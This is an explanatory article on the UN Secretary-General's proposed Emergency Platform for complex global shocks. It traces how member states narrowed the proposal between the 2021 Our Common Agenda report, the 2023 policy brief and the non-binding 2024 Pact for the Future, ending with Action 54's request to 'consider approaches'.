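# The UN Emergency Platform proposal and the Pact for the Future

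## What the Secretary-General proposed in 2021

In September 2021 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of ready-made procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others when a crisis hits much of the world at once, whatever the cause. He later asked the UN General Assembly for standing authority to use it, so that the Secretary-General would not need permission in each crisis. Member states declined, and in the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to such crises.

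### What a Secretary-General can do alone

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, the Secretariat, and has very little formal power over anyone else. Article 99 of the UN Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, gives the office one political power of its own, which is to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter the Secretary-General thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council does not have to act on such a matter. Guterres invoked the article in December 2023, over the war in Gaza.

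Otherwise, the Secretary-General relies on persuasion, helped by people's tendency to come when the UN invites them. A Secretary-General can ask presidents to a meeting, mediate quietly between governments, commission a study, or name a panel and staff it from the existing budget. Nobody has to attend a meeting or act afterwards. Even within what people loosely call the UN system, the Secretary-General cannot give orders to the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Monetary Fund, which have their own founding treaties, budgets and governing boards.

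To do anything more, a Secretary-General needs member states to act, usually through the Security Council or the General Assembly. The Council has 15 members, of which five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold a veto. It can impose sanctions or authorize force, and under Article 25 of the Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. The Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, approves the UN's budget, can create new UN bodies and can instruct the Secretariat. Those decisions take effect within the organization, but the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to governments, because the Charter has no equivalent of Article 25 for its resolutions. This limit was deliberate, and delegates at the San Francisco conference of 1945 voted down a Philippine proposal to let the Assembly make international law.

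A General Assembly resolution granting the Secretary-General standing authority would have changed what he was entitled to do, and perhaps made his invitation harder to ignore. It would not have obliged any state to attend, pay or share vaccines. The words "authority" and "automatic", used throughout the debate over the platform, suggest much greater power.

### From the anniversary declaration to Our Common Agenda

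The General Assembly adopted a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary without a vote on 21 September 2020, in the first year of COVID-19 (United Nations, 2020). In the text circulated five days earlier, heads of state and government made twelve commitments, the last under the heading "We will be prepared" (United Nations, 2020). They conceded that the pandemic "caught us off guard" and called it a reason to prepare for "not only health-related crises but also other challenges and crises". They also asked the Secretary-General to report back with recommendations within a year. Guterres had no other mandate for what followed, and the leaders had not mentioned a new mechanism.

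Guterres replied with *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a sixty-page United Nations report. It contains about 90 proposals, according to *Our Common Agenda Proposals Advance*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which follows UN negotiations. The proposals range from taxation to outer space, and the Emergency Platform takes up one paragraph.

Guterres wrote that COVID-19 had pushed another 124 million people into extreme poverty and might still "pale in comparison" with what could come next. The next disaster might be another pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, rapid environmental collapse, or a technology gone wrong. Since nobody could know which, he argued, preparations should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis".

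Vaccines were Guterres's most concrete case for an Emergency Platform, though the report does not present them as one. By mid-July 2021 the world had administered over 3.4 billion doses, very unevenly, and needed about 11 billion to reach 70 per cent of its population. A year and a half into the pandemic, Guterres was still calling for an emergency task force to bring together the countries that could make vaccines, WHO, the international financial institutions and others able to deal with the manufacturers. An Emergency Platform would have convened more or less the same group.

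### Paragraph 101

In paragraph 101 of the report, Guterres proposed "to work with Member States" to establish the platform, which "would not be a new permanent or standing body or institution". It would exist as a plan until a crisis came, and would stop operating once its work was done. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that managing global problems better did not require new institutions. States that dislike paying for new UN offices presumably welcomed this.

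The platform would also start by itself, "triggered automatically in crises of sufficient scale and magnitude". A strictly automatic trigger needs a numerical threshold, such as a number of deaths, an amount of lost output or a number of countries affected. Paragraph 101 contains no such threshold and leaves the criteria for switching the platform on and off to terms of reference that had not yet been written. Without a threshold, some person or body has to judge whether a crisis is big enough, and the paragraph does not specify who. "Automatically" could therefore mean that the platform starts whenever a set threshold is crossed, or that the Secretary-General decides without asking anyone's permission. Governments might well feel differently about the two. In 2023 Guterres settled on the second.

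The platform would cover every type of crisis. The argument for this breadth is that most existing arrangements cover only one field. WHO can declare a health emergency, and Guterres offered the platform as a complement to that power in a future pandemic. For a global economic crisis, he wrote, the world still lacked "pre-negotiated ways to convene relevant actors". A general procedure would at least cover crises that fall between fields and ones nobody had anticipated. But it would also be vaguer, so a government would find it much harder to see roughly what it was accepting than it does with the rules on disease outbreaks.

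Guterres also wanted the platform to include people who do not represent states. Paragraph 101 lists national leaders, UN agencies, country groupings, international financial institutions, regional bodies, civil society, the private sector, particular industries, research bodies and "other experts". This was a departure, at least on paper, because at the UN governments normally negotiate while everyone else lobbies or observes. Including companies makes sense in a vaccine shortage, since they make the doses. Guterres also left the question of who would choose the companies to the terms of reference.

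The remaining components are extra staff at short notice, named contacts, protocols for working with existing emergency arrangements, and regular exercises to find the gaps. None of them comes with a power to command or to spend. The platform's stated purpose is to make the most of "the convening role of the Secretary-General". Guterres was asking for a better way to call meetings, which can be missing when a crisis crosses several fields.

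### The companion proposals

Guterres paired the platform for responding to crises with proposals for anticipating them. A Futures Lab would bring together the UN's scattered work on forecasting and long-term planning and help governments do their own. The UN would draw on the Lab's work to give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years.

Other proposals concerned people not yet born. Guterres suggested a Special Envoy to represent those expected to be born over the coming century, and a Declaration on Future Generations to set out what the living owe them, with some way of monitoring how governments deal with long-term problems. States adopted such a declaration in 2024. He also invited them to consider turning the Trusteeship Council, the UN organ that once supervised territories on their way to self-government and has been idle since 1994, into a forum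 that deliberates on behalf of later generations. He could not make this change himself because, as he acknowledged in the United Nations report, any decision about the UN's main organs belongs to member states.

Two further proposals were meant to help states agree on the rest. A High-Level Advisory Board led by former heads of state and government would study where international governance most needed improvement, and could consider the Emergency Platform as part of that work. Leaders would then make decisions at a Summit of the Future. Guterres wanted to hold it alongside the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September 2023, and suggested seven tracks, including "Major risks and agreement on an Emergency Platform". The Summit took place a year later than he proposed.

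### A first test: the Global Crisis Response Group

Guterres tried something similar before the Summit. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up the prices of grain, fuel and fertilizer together. Expensive fuel makes fertilizer and transport more expensive, expensive fertilizer raises the price of food, and governments that subsidize fertilizer or food borrow more just as interest rates rise. No single UN agency covers all of these problems. In April 2022 Guterres convened a Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance.

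*Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), the UN policy brief in which Guterres later detailed the platform, describes how the Group operated. Its champions were six heads of state and government, from Bangladesh, Barbados, Denmark, Germany, Indonesia and Senegal. A steering committee under the Deputy Secretary-General coordinated the UN agencies. Companies, academics and civil society organizations were involved more loosely. The food workstream alone dealt with commodity traders, multinational businesses, trade unions and associations of producers and processors. The Group published analysis and recommendations, and lobbied on behalf of the people worst affected.

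The Assembly quickly welcomed the initiative in resolution 76/264 of May 2022 and took note "with appreciation" of the Group's first report. Guterres had already set up the Group without any new authority, and nobody seems to have objected.

How much the Group helped is harder to establish. The brief is Guterres's account of his own initiative, and it lists whom the Group brought together but does not measure what changed as a result, such as food prices, lending or shipments. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a memo for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits the Group with coordinating a response to the cost-of-living crisis, but that is little evidence of whether people were better fed.

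The episode can be used to argue for or against the platform. A sceptic can point out that the Secretary-General assembled presidents, agencies and grain traders within weeks, using only the powers of the office, and received the Assembly's thanks. The sceptic can then ask why a standing mandate is needed. Hoffman sees two innovations in the platform, a predictable and rapid procedure and an unusually wide range of participants, and the Group already had the second. A government that wants to limit the Secretary-General's discretion might even consider the 2022 arrangement ideal, because the Assembly could decide whether to endorse the Group after seeing what it was.

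The Group could not show that the same thing would happen next time. It existed because one Secretary-General chose to create it, and the far larger shock of COVID-19 had produced vaccine schemes and many appeals but, in Guterres's own judgment, no properly coordinated response. In the United Nations brief, he put "a rapid, predictable and structured international response" first among the lessons of the two crises. He saw a lack of reliability more than a lack of legal power. On this evidence, the need for reliability seems the better argument for the platform, though a narrower one. It supports written procedures and trained staff more clearly than a permanent grant of authority.

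### What states asked in 2022

By then member states had already held their first substantial discussions of the idea. The Assembly adopted resolution 76/6 by consensus on 15 November 2021, giving its President, Abdulla Shahid of the Maldives, the job of organizing talks on all of Our Common Agenda. Shahid held five rounds in February and March 2022. In a closing speech, Shahid counted ten panel discussions and more than 350 statements from member states and observers (United Nations, 2022).

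The platform came up in the fourth round, which Shahid (2022) scheduled for 3 and 4 March under the title "Protecting our planet and being prepared for the future", with a day of speeches in the Assembly Hall and a day of panels. The plan that the United Nations (2021) sent out in December scheduled the platform (paragraph 101) for the same two days as climate finance, biodiversity, the Futures Lab, the envoy and the declaration for future generations, and the Trusteeship Council. That left too little time to negotiate the details of an emergency mechanism, and the format did not require it.

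Shahid circulated a summary of all five rounds on 20 May 2022. Guterres cited it in the United Nations brief, reporting that states viewed the proposal "positively" and saw its value for complex global crises. They wanted to know more about the platform's activation criteria, funding, membership, terms of reference and scope. They also insisted that it fit in with existing mechanisms and not duplicate the work of other parts of the UN. They invited Guterres to develop the idea further for the Summit.

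Guterres had every reason to stress how warmly states received the proposal, but Hoffman, drawing partly on a civil society coalition's report of the same sessions, also found that most states valued the idea and backed exploring it, while some had reservations. Support was easy to give because there was not yet much to oppose. Paragraph 101 had left nearly everything the states asked about to the terms of reference. Governments that welcomed the platform's purpose in March 2022 and asked to see the mechanism could still reject that mechanism once it was on paper.

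Guterres kept the platform among the possible outcomes of the Summit when he briefed states in August 2022, according to IISD's *Twin Summits to Pave Way for Sustainable Equitable Inclusive Future*. He presented it as a way to manage future global crises quickly and in a coordinated manner. The answers to the states' questions followed in March 2023.

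## The 2023 design and the Advisory Board's report

Guterres launched the policy brief on 9 March 2023, along with one on future generations. Kosolapova, who summarized the proposal for IISD, writes that they were the first of eleven briefs for the Summit negotiations. A year earlier, governments had asked about activation, funding, membership and scope. The United Nations brief on the platform addresses each of these, though not always fully.

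### What counts as a complex global shock

Guterres defined a complex global shock as something that severely disrupts life for a "significant proportion" of the world's people and causes "secondary impacts across multiple sectors". So a crisis has to be very large and spread from one sector into others, as when a disease closes schools and factories. He excluded emergencies that one sector can handle alone, and local, national or regional ones without global consequences. Hoffman counts 25 million people in need in Sudan and 11 million displaced within the country, but notes that such a war may not qualify because its effects may stay mostly inside one territory.

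The definition sets no numerical threshold for "severely" or "significant". Guterres wrote that there had been "at least" two cases this century, and named COVID-19 in 2020 and the global cost-of-living crisis of 2022. The 2008 financial crisis seems to fit the definition too. Hoffman puts it first among three episodes that shaped the idea, but Guterres mentioned it only as the moment when the G20, a group of large economies, began to meet at the level of heads of state and government.

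For the future he listed seven kinds of possible shock:

- large climatic or environmental events that cause major economic disruption or environmental damage
- pandemics with cascading secondary effects
- events involving a biological agent, deliberate or accidental
- disruptions to global flows of goods, people or finance
- large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, or the loss of digital connectivity
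- a major event in outer space that disrupts critical systems on Earth
- unforeseen "black swan" events

The list does not mention AI by name. Guterres had named war and nuclear events in 2021, but the list omits them, perhaps to avoid overlap with the Security Council's responsibilities. Their consequences could still fall under disrupted flows of goods, as the 2022 crisis did. Because the list ends with "black swans", it excludes nothing and is best read as a set of examples.

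### Who decides

The Secretary-General would decide when to convene a platform after consulting the President of the General Assembly, the President of the Security Council "as appropriate", the relevant national authorities or regional organizations, and the agencies and financial institutions with a mandate in the affected sectors. None of them could block his decision. The two presidents are diplomats who serve for one year in the General Assembly and one month in the Security Council, so consulting them falls well short of consulting the member states.

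Guterres named four factors that "could" enter into the decision:

- **Severity:** how acute the first and secondary effects are, using measures such as the number of people harmed, global economic indicators or the scale of environmental damage.
- **Reach:** how many people, countries or regions the crisis affects.
- **Complexity:** whether it calls for cooperation across several sectors, within governments as well as between organizations.
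- **Existing mechanisms:** whether an arrangement for one sector could cope, and whether a platform could give that arrangement extra political support.

The last factor could favour a platform whether or not WHO could handle a pandemic, because even if WHO could, a platform might still help by lobbying presidents on its behalf.

### How a platform would run

Agencies with the right expertise would lend staff to a task team. The UN would draw up a roster and sign memorandums of understanding with the agencies in advance, so that staff could move "immediately and automatically". The team would write a response strategy and supply data, analysis and policy recommendations. Agencies would keep running their own operations. In a famine, for example, the World Food Programme would still deliver the food, while the platform dealt with heads of government and others who could remove obstacles.

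Paragraph 101 had left open who would pick the companies, charities and experts. Guterres now gave that job to the Secretary-General. Every participant would have to commit money, technical help, lobbying or a "significant policy shift". For instance, a government might lift an export ban, or a manufacturer might set aside vaccine doses for poor countries. Participants would also have to accept accountability for delivering, but the brief contains no penalty or procedure for those who fail to. Hoffman reports particular concern about companies and civil society groups, whose legal responsibilities are less clear than those of states, and a call for a code of conduct to cover them.

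The UN would cover the initial operating costs from existing resources. It would then ask agencies and others for support, mostly more seconded staff, and might try to raise money for particular activities.

Each platform would have a finite term depending on the type of shock, and the Secretary-General could extend it "for such time as necessary". Guterres set no maximum and gave the Assembly no vote on extensions. He insisted that a platform would never become a standing body, but under these rules one could last for years if a Secretary-General kept renewing it. Hoffman describes worries about a "permanent emergency" and demands for a proper exit plan, partly because suddenly withdrawing resources could itself do damage. The Assembly would receive regular reports, though the brief does not specify how often. It could presumably also revoke the authority it had granted, but only by negotiating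 a new resolution.

### What Guterres asked the Assembly to decide

The brief ends with seventeen elements for member states to put in the Pact for the Future. Most only recall, note, recognize or emphasize something. Four begin with "Decide", and the most important of these would give the Secretary-General "a standing authority to automatically convene and operationalize" a platform in complex global shocks of "significant scale, severity and reach".

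Under the other three decisions, the platform would be a set of protocols and not an institution, the Secretary-General would consult the people and bodies listed above, and, in a complex global shock, he would convene a platform with seven objectives, from political leadership to making participants keep their pledges. Guterres also wanted the Assembly to agree to the extendable term, request the regular reports, and ask multilateral agencies to report to him during a shock. The last elements are reassurances that a platform would respect state sovereignty and not interfere with the mandates of other UN bodies.

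The seventeen elements include neither the definition nor the full set of four factors. The Assembly would have granted the authority using the words "scale, severity and reach", while the fuller tests remained in a brief it had not adopted. The UN system would have written the detailed protocols internally after the vote. A later Secretary-General could have weighed crises quite differently without asking anyone. This gap seems more serious than the missing numbers and easier to fix, since Guterres could have added the factors to his request.

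### Applying the four factors to 2022

The cost-of-living crisis shows how the test would work. On severity, Guterres wrote that the crisis affected "over a billion people", or roughly one person in eight. Reach also depends partly on the number of people affected, so the same figure must be used again, because the text of the brief includes no count of countries and no estimate of lost output. Complexity is the easiest to establish, because problems in food, energy and finance were each making the others worse. Among existing mechanisms, the World Food Programme could deliver food and the IMF could lend, but neither was responsible for the whole problem.

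The crisis meets the criteria, as was almost certain given that Guterres had chosen it as one of his two models. Even in this clear case, much depends on judgement, because the brief does not specify whether one person in eight is a "significant proportion" of humanity, or whether one in twenty would have been enough.

A platform would have differed in a few ways from the Global Crisis Response Group that Guterres convened. A roster and signed agreements might have saved some of the weeks between the invasion in February 2022 and the Group's creation in April. The Assembly would have asked the IMF, the World Bank and the UN agencies to report to the Secretary-General, and each participant would have had to make a definite commitment. The Secretary-General would also have held a formal round of consultations. Russia's ambassador was President of the Security Council that February, and theכwords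 "as appropriate" were presumably meant for such situations.

A platform would have had no money of its own and no power over exports. The UN's most concrete contribution on food that year was probably the July deal that let Ukraine ship grain through the Black Sea. The UN and Turkey negotiated it with the two warring governments, and it is hard to see how a platform would have sped up those talks. The platform's advantages over the Group were mostly better preparation and a written record.

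### Automatic convening and the missing threshold

Guterres asked for authority to convene a platform "automatically", but then described a process involving an assessment, consultations and a decision by one person. "Automatically" therefore adds nothing to "standing authority".

In presenting the Stimson Center's 2023 report on global governance, Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen thought a truly automatic trigger unsuitable for a platform meant to deal with uncertainty. Guterres evidently agreed. According to Hoffman, Guterres deliberately left out numerical criteria because he thought such data could mislead. The seven kinds of shock have no common unit of measurement, and a solar storm that knocked out satellites might kill almost nobody directly. Numbers can also arrive too late. When WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, there were fewer than 10,000 confirmed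 cases. Any threshold based on cases or deaths that was high enough to mean "global" would not have been reached for months.

Hoffman notes that some people want fixed metrics as the trigger, to keep politics out of the decision. A Secretary-General needs the support of the Security Council's permanent members for reappointment and may hesitate to declare a global shock that embarrasses one of them. With a fixed threshold, he could tell them he had no choice. A threshold would also guard against the bias towards the Global North that Yusuf and colleagues see in ideas of what counts as a "global" shock, but only if the metrics were well chosen, because national averages can hide the people who are worst off.

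Judgement still seems a better way to start a platform than an automatic threshold, because the possible crises have so little in common. But a threshold could have supplemented judgement by requiring the Secretary-General to decide whether to convene a platform and give the Assembly his reasons within, say, two weeks. Guterres did not propose this, so under his design a Secretary-General could have decided not to convene a platform without explaining why.

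### Agencies with two masters, and no new money

Guterres wanted UN agencies and international financial institutions to "cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General" during a shock while remaining "fully accountable to their respective governing bodies". If a platform's strategy called for cheap emergency loans but the IMF's executive board, where richer countries have more votes, preferred stricter terms, the IMF's managing director would have to follow the board. "Report to" could then mean little more than "keep informed". Guterres cited Chapter IX of the Charter in support, but under that chapter the UN can make recommendations for coordinating the agencies and cannot instruct them.

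Such reporting might still help, because an agency head who has to explain to presidents why nothing has happened may well move faster. But Guterres had himself blamed poor responses partly on a lack of incentives to work together, and partly on mandates and lines of accountability that discourage it, and his design did not change those mandates or lines of accountability.

The lack of money is a similar problem. In his account of COVID-19, Guterres listed the failure to get adequate finance to developing countries alongside the failure to share vaccines, but a platform could only press others to lend or give. Judging by Hoffman's figures, that would be hard. The number of people needing humanitarian assistance rose from just over 80 million in 2013 to more than 406 million in 2022, and UN-coordinated appeals routinely went more than a third unfunded. He also reports that some critics saw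 the platform as closer to public relations than to a commitment of resources.

That is a bit harsh on a proposal for convening people, which was never presented as a fund. Asking for a new budget line would also have given governments another reason to refuse. But the experts on a task team would be seconded from the agencies already dealing with the crisis, a drawback the brief doesn't address.

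### The Advisory Board

The other UN report of that spring was *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), by the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which Guterres had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. The Board released it on 18 April, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *UN Advisory Board urges global action to tackle crisis* (2023), almost six weeks after Guterres published his design for the platform. Hoffman dates the report to 2022, but it has a 2023 copyright and cites web pages last accessed in March 2023. Hoffman probably confused the report's date with the year Guterres appointed the Board, which Gulf Today's *Shift in global governance is needed to tackle climate crisis* (2023) gives as 2022.

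Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former President of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former Prime Minister of Sweden, led the Board. The ten other members included Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then a senior minister in Singapore; Xu Bu, the president of a Chinese institute of international studies; and Poonam Ghimire, a Nepali climate activist. Guterres asked the Board for options ahead of the Summit and encouraged it to build on the proposals in *Our Common Agenda*.

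The Board recommended six "transformative shifts". The first would give civil society, cities and companies a larger and more accountable role in global decisions. The second covers the environment and clean energy, and the third covers the World Bank, the IMF and debt. The fourth, on digital technology, would establish common principles for governing data. The fifth would reform the Security Council and strengthen the UN's work on preventing conflict, and the sixth would prepare governments for risks that cross borders, such as pandemics and organized crime.

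The Advisory Board mentioned the Emergency Platform only twice. One mention was in an endnote, which described the platform as a way to "pre-position actors for another moment like the COVID-19 pandemic" and added that the Board's own recommendations would strengthen such efforts. Guterres could cite the Board as sympathetic to the idea, but he could hardly claim that it had examined the proposal, since it took no position on the standing authority, the trigger or the choice of participants.

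The other mention is in the Board's proposal for a "data impact hub", a network of public and private organizations that would promise in advance to share certain data in a crisis, with safeguards already agreed. The Board thought the hub could help both the Global Crisis Response Group and the platform. The hub would have filled a gap, because Guterres had promised participants timely and accurate data without explaining how the UN would get it from the companies and governments that hold it.

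The Board's view on handling several global risks together was close to Guterres's. It wanted governments to adopt a definition of collective security that included environmental damage, organized crime and inequality as well as war, and to take nuclear weapons out of their separate "governance silo". It imagined future governance as "connective tissue" between knowledge of risks and the organizations best able to act on them, rather than as heavy permanent bodies. But most of its recommendations dealt with one risk at a time: a council of national leaders on pandemic threats, an independent body to monitor global health, a commission on military nuclear risks, and a global strategy on organized crime.

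Separate bodies can develop expertise that a general procedure lacks, but they do not help in a crisis that none of them covers. They could also interfere with an Emergency Platform. In the next pandemic, both the proposed council and a platform would bring national leaders together with UN agencies and financial institutions, and the Board did not explain which would lead.

The Board came closer to an automatic trigger in its chapter on finance. It wanted the IMF to set up lending that pre-qualified countries would receive once set conditions were met. It also wanted set conditions for issuing special drawing rights, reserve assets that the IMF distributes to its members and that they can exchange for currency. The 2021 issue, worth about $650 billion, had gone mostly to advanced economies because the IMF allocates these assets in proportion to each country's financial stake. A fixed trigger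 is easier to defend in finance than for the platform because a shortage of foreign currency can be measured. It would also release money, which Guterres's design could not do.

The Board also criticized the UN's habit of deciding by consensus, which usually means that nobody objects. It argued that this lets a few states block what nearly everyone else wants, and it proposed qualified majorities for some global questions. Kosolapova notes that governments were to agree the Pact for the Future by consensus, so the standing authority would have to be acceptable to all of them.

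## How member states rewrote the proposal in 2024

Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on the Pact for the Future through their ambassadors to the UN, Antje Leendertse and Neville Gertze. As co-facilitators, they wrote a draft, heard governments' views on it, and then wrote another. In their covering letter to the first draft (United Nations, 2024), they reported more than 80 submissions from delegations, totalling about 620 pages, and said they hoped for a concise Pact.

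The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) came out on 26 January, followed by Rev.1 on 14 May, Rev.2 on 17 July, Rev.3 on 27 August and Rev.4 on 13 September. The General Assembly adopted the final version, *The Pact for the Future* (2024), on 22 September.

| Version | What states would ask of the Secretary-General | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January | "Encourage" him to write protocols and convene "an Emergency Platform" | Respect for sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence |
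| Rev.1, 14 May | "Convene and operationalize emergency platforms" | A finite period for each platform; no duplication of intergovernmental processes |
| Rev.2, 17 July | Develop protocols, including criteria for starting and ending platforms | National ownership and consent; no interference with the Security Council |
| Rev.3, 27 August | Present protocols for states to consider | Armed conflict alone is not a complex global shock |
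| Rev.4, 13 September | "Consider approaches" | "Within existing authorities"; no mention of platforms |
| Adopted Pact, 22 September | As in Rev.4 | As in Rev.4 |

### From "convene" to "consider"

The zero draft, the first that governments saw, did not include the words "standing authority". In it, states would only "encourage" the Secretary-General to convene an Emergency Platform when a shock affected several regions and needed a coordinated response. That might have been enough, since he can call meetings anyway. But the draft also left out Guterres's request that agencies report to him during a shock and his requirement that every participant make a definite commitment.

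Rev.1 was stronger. States would have requested the Secretary-General to convene platforms "in response to future complex global shocks", in effect giving him standing authority to do so without returning to the Assembly each time. The co-facilitators also now wrote of emergency platforms in the plural and in lower case, probably to reassure governments that each shock would get its own temporary platform and that no permanent body would result. They wanted the Secretary-General to consult governments on the protocols but gave governments no vote on them.

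Rev.2 dropped the direct request for the Secretary-General to convene platforms. Instead, he would develop protocols with criteria for "triggering and phasing out" platforms, but the draft did not specify who would decide that a crisis met the criteria. Guterres might have assumed that he would, as he had proposed in 2023. A government that disliked this could have used the consultations to press for a vote in the Assembly.

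Under Rev.3, the Secretary-General would only have presented the protocols for states to consider, so governments could have delayed the first platform indefinitely by never finishing. The co-facilitators also added that an armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock, although it can have effects across several sectors. Under that wording, the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would not have counted as a complex global shock, but the food and fuel crisis that followed could have.

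Rev.3 came out less than a month before the Summit, according to Gertze's accompanying letter (United Nations, *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future*, 2024). The co-facilitators put the draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless a state objected by 3 September. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reports that UN officials told civil society groups on 5 September that silence had been broken. IISD does not name the objectors.

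The closest thing to an admission came a month later, in a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, spoke for a "like-minded group" of 16 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Egypt and Cuba, and said the group had broken silence on some provisions of the Pact and its annexes. He did not specify which draft. He then criticized paragraphs on trade, human rights, climate finance and the international financial institutions, but did not mention shocks. No public source identifies the governments that had the platforms removed, so blaming this group would be a guess.

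The removal seems to have surprised people who followed the talks closely. Hoffman, whose memo came out on 5 September, expected that some type of coordination mechanism "will be agreed to". Rev.4, which came out eight days later, did not include one.

### What Action 54 asks for

In Action 54 of the adopted Pact, member states ask the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to making the UN respond better to complex global shocks. He has to consult them and stay "within existing authorities". The wording is the same as in Rev.4, where it was Action 56. Action 54 contains no platform under either name, no protocols and no trigger, and the phrase "within existing authorities" means the request cannot be read as granting a new power. Accounts that credit the Pact with creating or authorizing an Emergency Platform are therefore wrong.

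Action 54 also has no deadline, and a Secretary-General could comply with it by considering the matter without doing anything further. States did set deadlines in the neighboring actions. In Action 53, on alternatives to gross domestic product, they asked for an expert group that would present its work during the Assembly's eightieth session (September 2025 to September 2026). In Action 55, they asked for recommendations on working with local authorities by the end of the seventy-ninth session.

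Guterres did get a definition of complex global shocks, which the Assembly now describes as events that severely harm "a significant proportion of countries and the global population" and affect several sectors. His 2023 definition counted only people. Adding countries narrows it, at least on a literal reading, because a disaster confined to India and China would affect more than a third of humanity but only two countries.

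States also promised to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening governments and engaging others during crises. This gives some political backing to any future initiative like the Global Crisis Response Group of 2022, which needed no new authority. States made the wording more cautious here too, changing his role from "coordinate the whole multilateral system" in Rev.1 and Rev.2 to "promote the coordination" of it in the Pact.

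### The objections and the replies

None of the speakers in the October debate mentioned emergency platforms, although the European Union regretted the removal of an action on climate and security. The case against the platforms therefore has to be reconstructed from the changes between drafts, Hoffman's survey of the arguments, and what governments said about similar matters elsewhere in the Pact.

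Concerns about sovereignty had the clearest effect on the text. A government might worry that a platform would put pressure on the country where a crisis began, or give outsiders a say in its response. A platform could not compel anyone, and the zero draft already required it to respect sovereignty, but the co-facilitators still added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles in Rev.2, and the phrase remained in the Pact. Consent is an old rule of humanitarian aid, set out in a 1991 General Assembly resolution. It suits an earthquake, where one government can accept or refuse help, but is harder to apply to a pandemic or a financial crash. If every affected state had to consent, any of them could block the response, and if each consented only to what happened on its own territory, the principle would add little to existing law.

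Successive drafts made more concessions to worries about duplication. The zero draft protected the UN's principal organs and intergovernmental bodies. Rev.1 added the specialized agencies, Rev.2 added other UN entities, and by Rev.4 the protections also covered the UN's existing coordinating bodies and its coordinating role in humanitarian emergencies. Many governments that otherwise agreed on little disliked overlapping bodies. Russia and five other states wanted the Secretary-General to investigate duplication across the UN, Cuba warned against using new digital proposals to expand the bureaucracy, and the United States and Switzerland cautioned against duplicating existing work on artificial intelligence.

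Guterres answered that a platform would support the agencies and leave their operations alone. This is fair but incomplete, because a body meant to coordinate health, food and finance is bound to overlap with the bodies responsible for each. A strict ban on duplication would have left it very little to do. The better defence is that some overlap is worthwhile if it restarts a stalled response, but none of the drafts allowed for that.

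Guterres had asked governments to extend the Secretary-General's power before anyone had written the protocols. Rev.2's compromise on this point lasted six weeks. It seems a reasonable one, since governments would have seen the criteria before a platform existed.

Hoffman predicted that China and the Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, would object to the definition. He thought they would probably argue that a crisis becomes "global" only when it hurts rich states, so the world would mobilize for the powerful and leave poor countries to deal with their own emergencies. He cites the debt crisis and the recent surge in inflation, which did far more damage in the Global South than in the donor countries where they originated.

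The definition itself only weakly supports the objection. It is based on the number of people and countries affected, not on lost output. Most people and countries are in the developing world, so a debt crisis across Africa and South Asia could qualify without touching Europe. From Rev.1 on, the drafts also included a sentence saying that such shocks fall hardest on the poorest. The objection is stronger when applied to whoever uses the definition, because a Secretary-General may well notice the large powers' crises first, and the drafts contained nothing to prevent that.

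Governments disagreed about the role of companies and non-governmental organizations (NGOs). In October, Russia complained of an attempt to put NGOs on a par with states in decisions about technology. Canada thought the Pact had failed to include civil society meaningfully, and Australia wanted companies and experts to have a larger role in digital governance. The passage on shocks moved slightly toward Russia's position. Rev.1 and Rev.2 called for a "multistakeholder" response, which by Rev.4 had become "whole-of-government, whole-of-society", although the Secretary-General may still "engage with relevant stakeholders". The drafters could have met Russia's objection by letting companies make commitments without giving them a say in the strategy.

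Guterres had wanted the international financial institutions at the centre of a platform, but in October the United States insisted that the Pact "does not and cannot bind" them. Hoffman argued that platforms would depend on political will and funding however well governments designed them. That is a reason to doubt their effect but a weak reason to refuse them, since a badly funded response is presumably worse without coordination. The question of funding did not arise in the end, because when the Secretariat told the Assembly which paragraphs of the Pact would or might need extra money, it did not include the paragraph on shocks.

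### The Russian amendment and the vote

In 2022 the Assembly had decided that governments should agree the Pact by consensus before the Summit. Russia's representative, Sergey Vershinin, said they had not reached consensus when the Summit opened on 22 September 2024. In the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), he complained that delegations had never met to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators had favoured Western countries. Akram also criticized the method in October, though more politely, but South Africa called the negotiations "intensive and transparent".

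Vershinin wanted governments to keep negotiating. Failing that, he asked them to add a paragraph that Russia had submitted with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024) would have reaffirmed that governments make the UN's decisions and that the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". The principle comes from Article 2(7) of the Charter, so most governments could hardly object. But the sponsors also wanted the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its funds and programmes were obeying it, and to propose ways to avoid duplication. That would have given the sponsors a regular opening to challenge UN work, including on human rights.

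The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Mexico argued that nobody had raised the amendment's text during the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that the amendment's substance had come up and the negotiators had ignored it.

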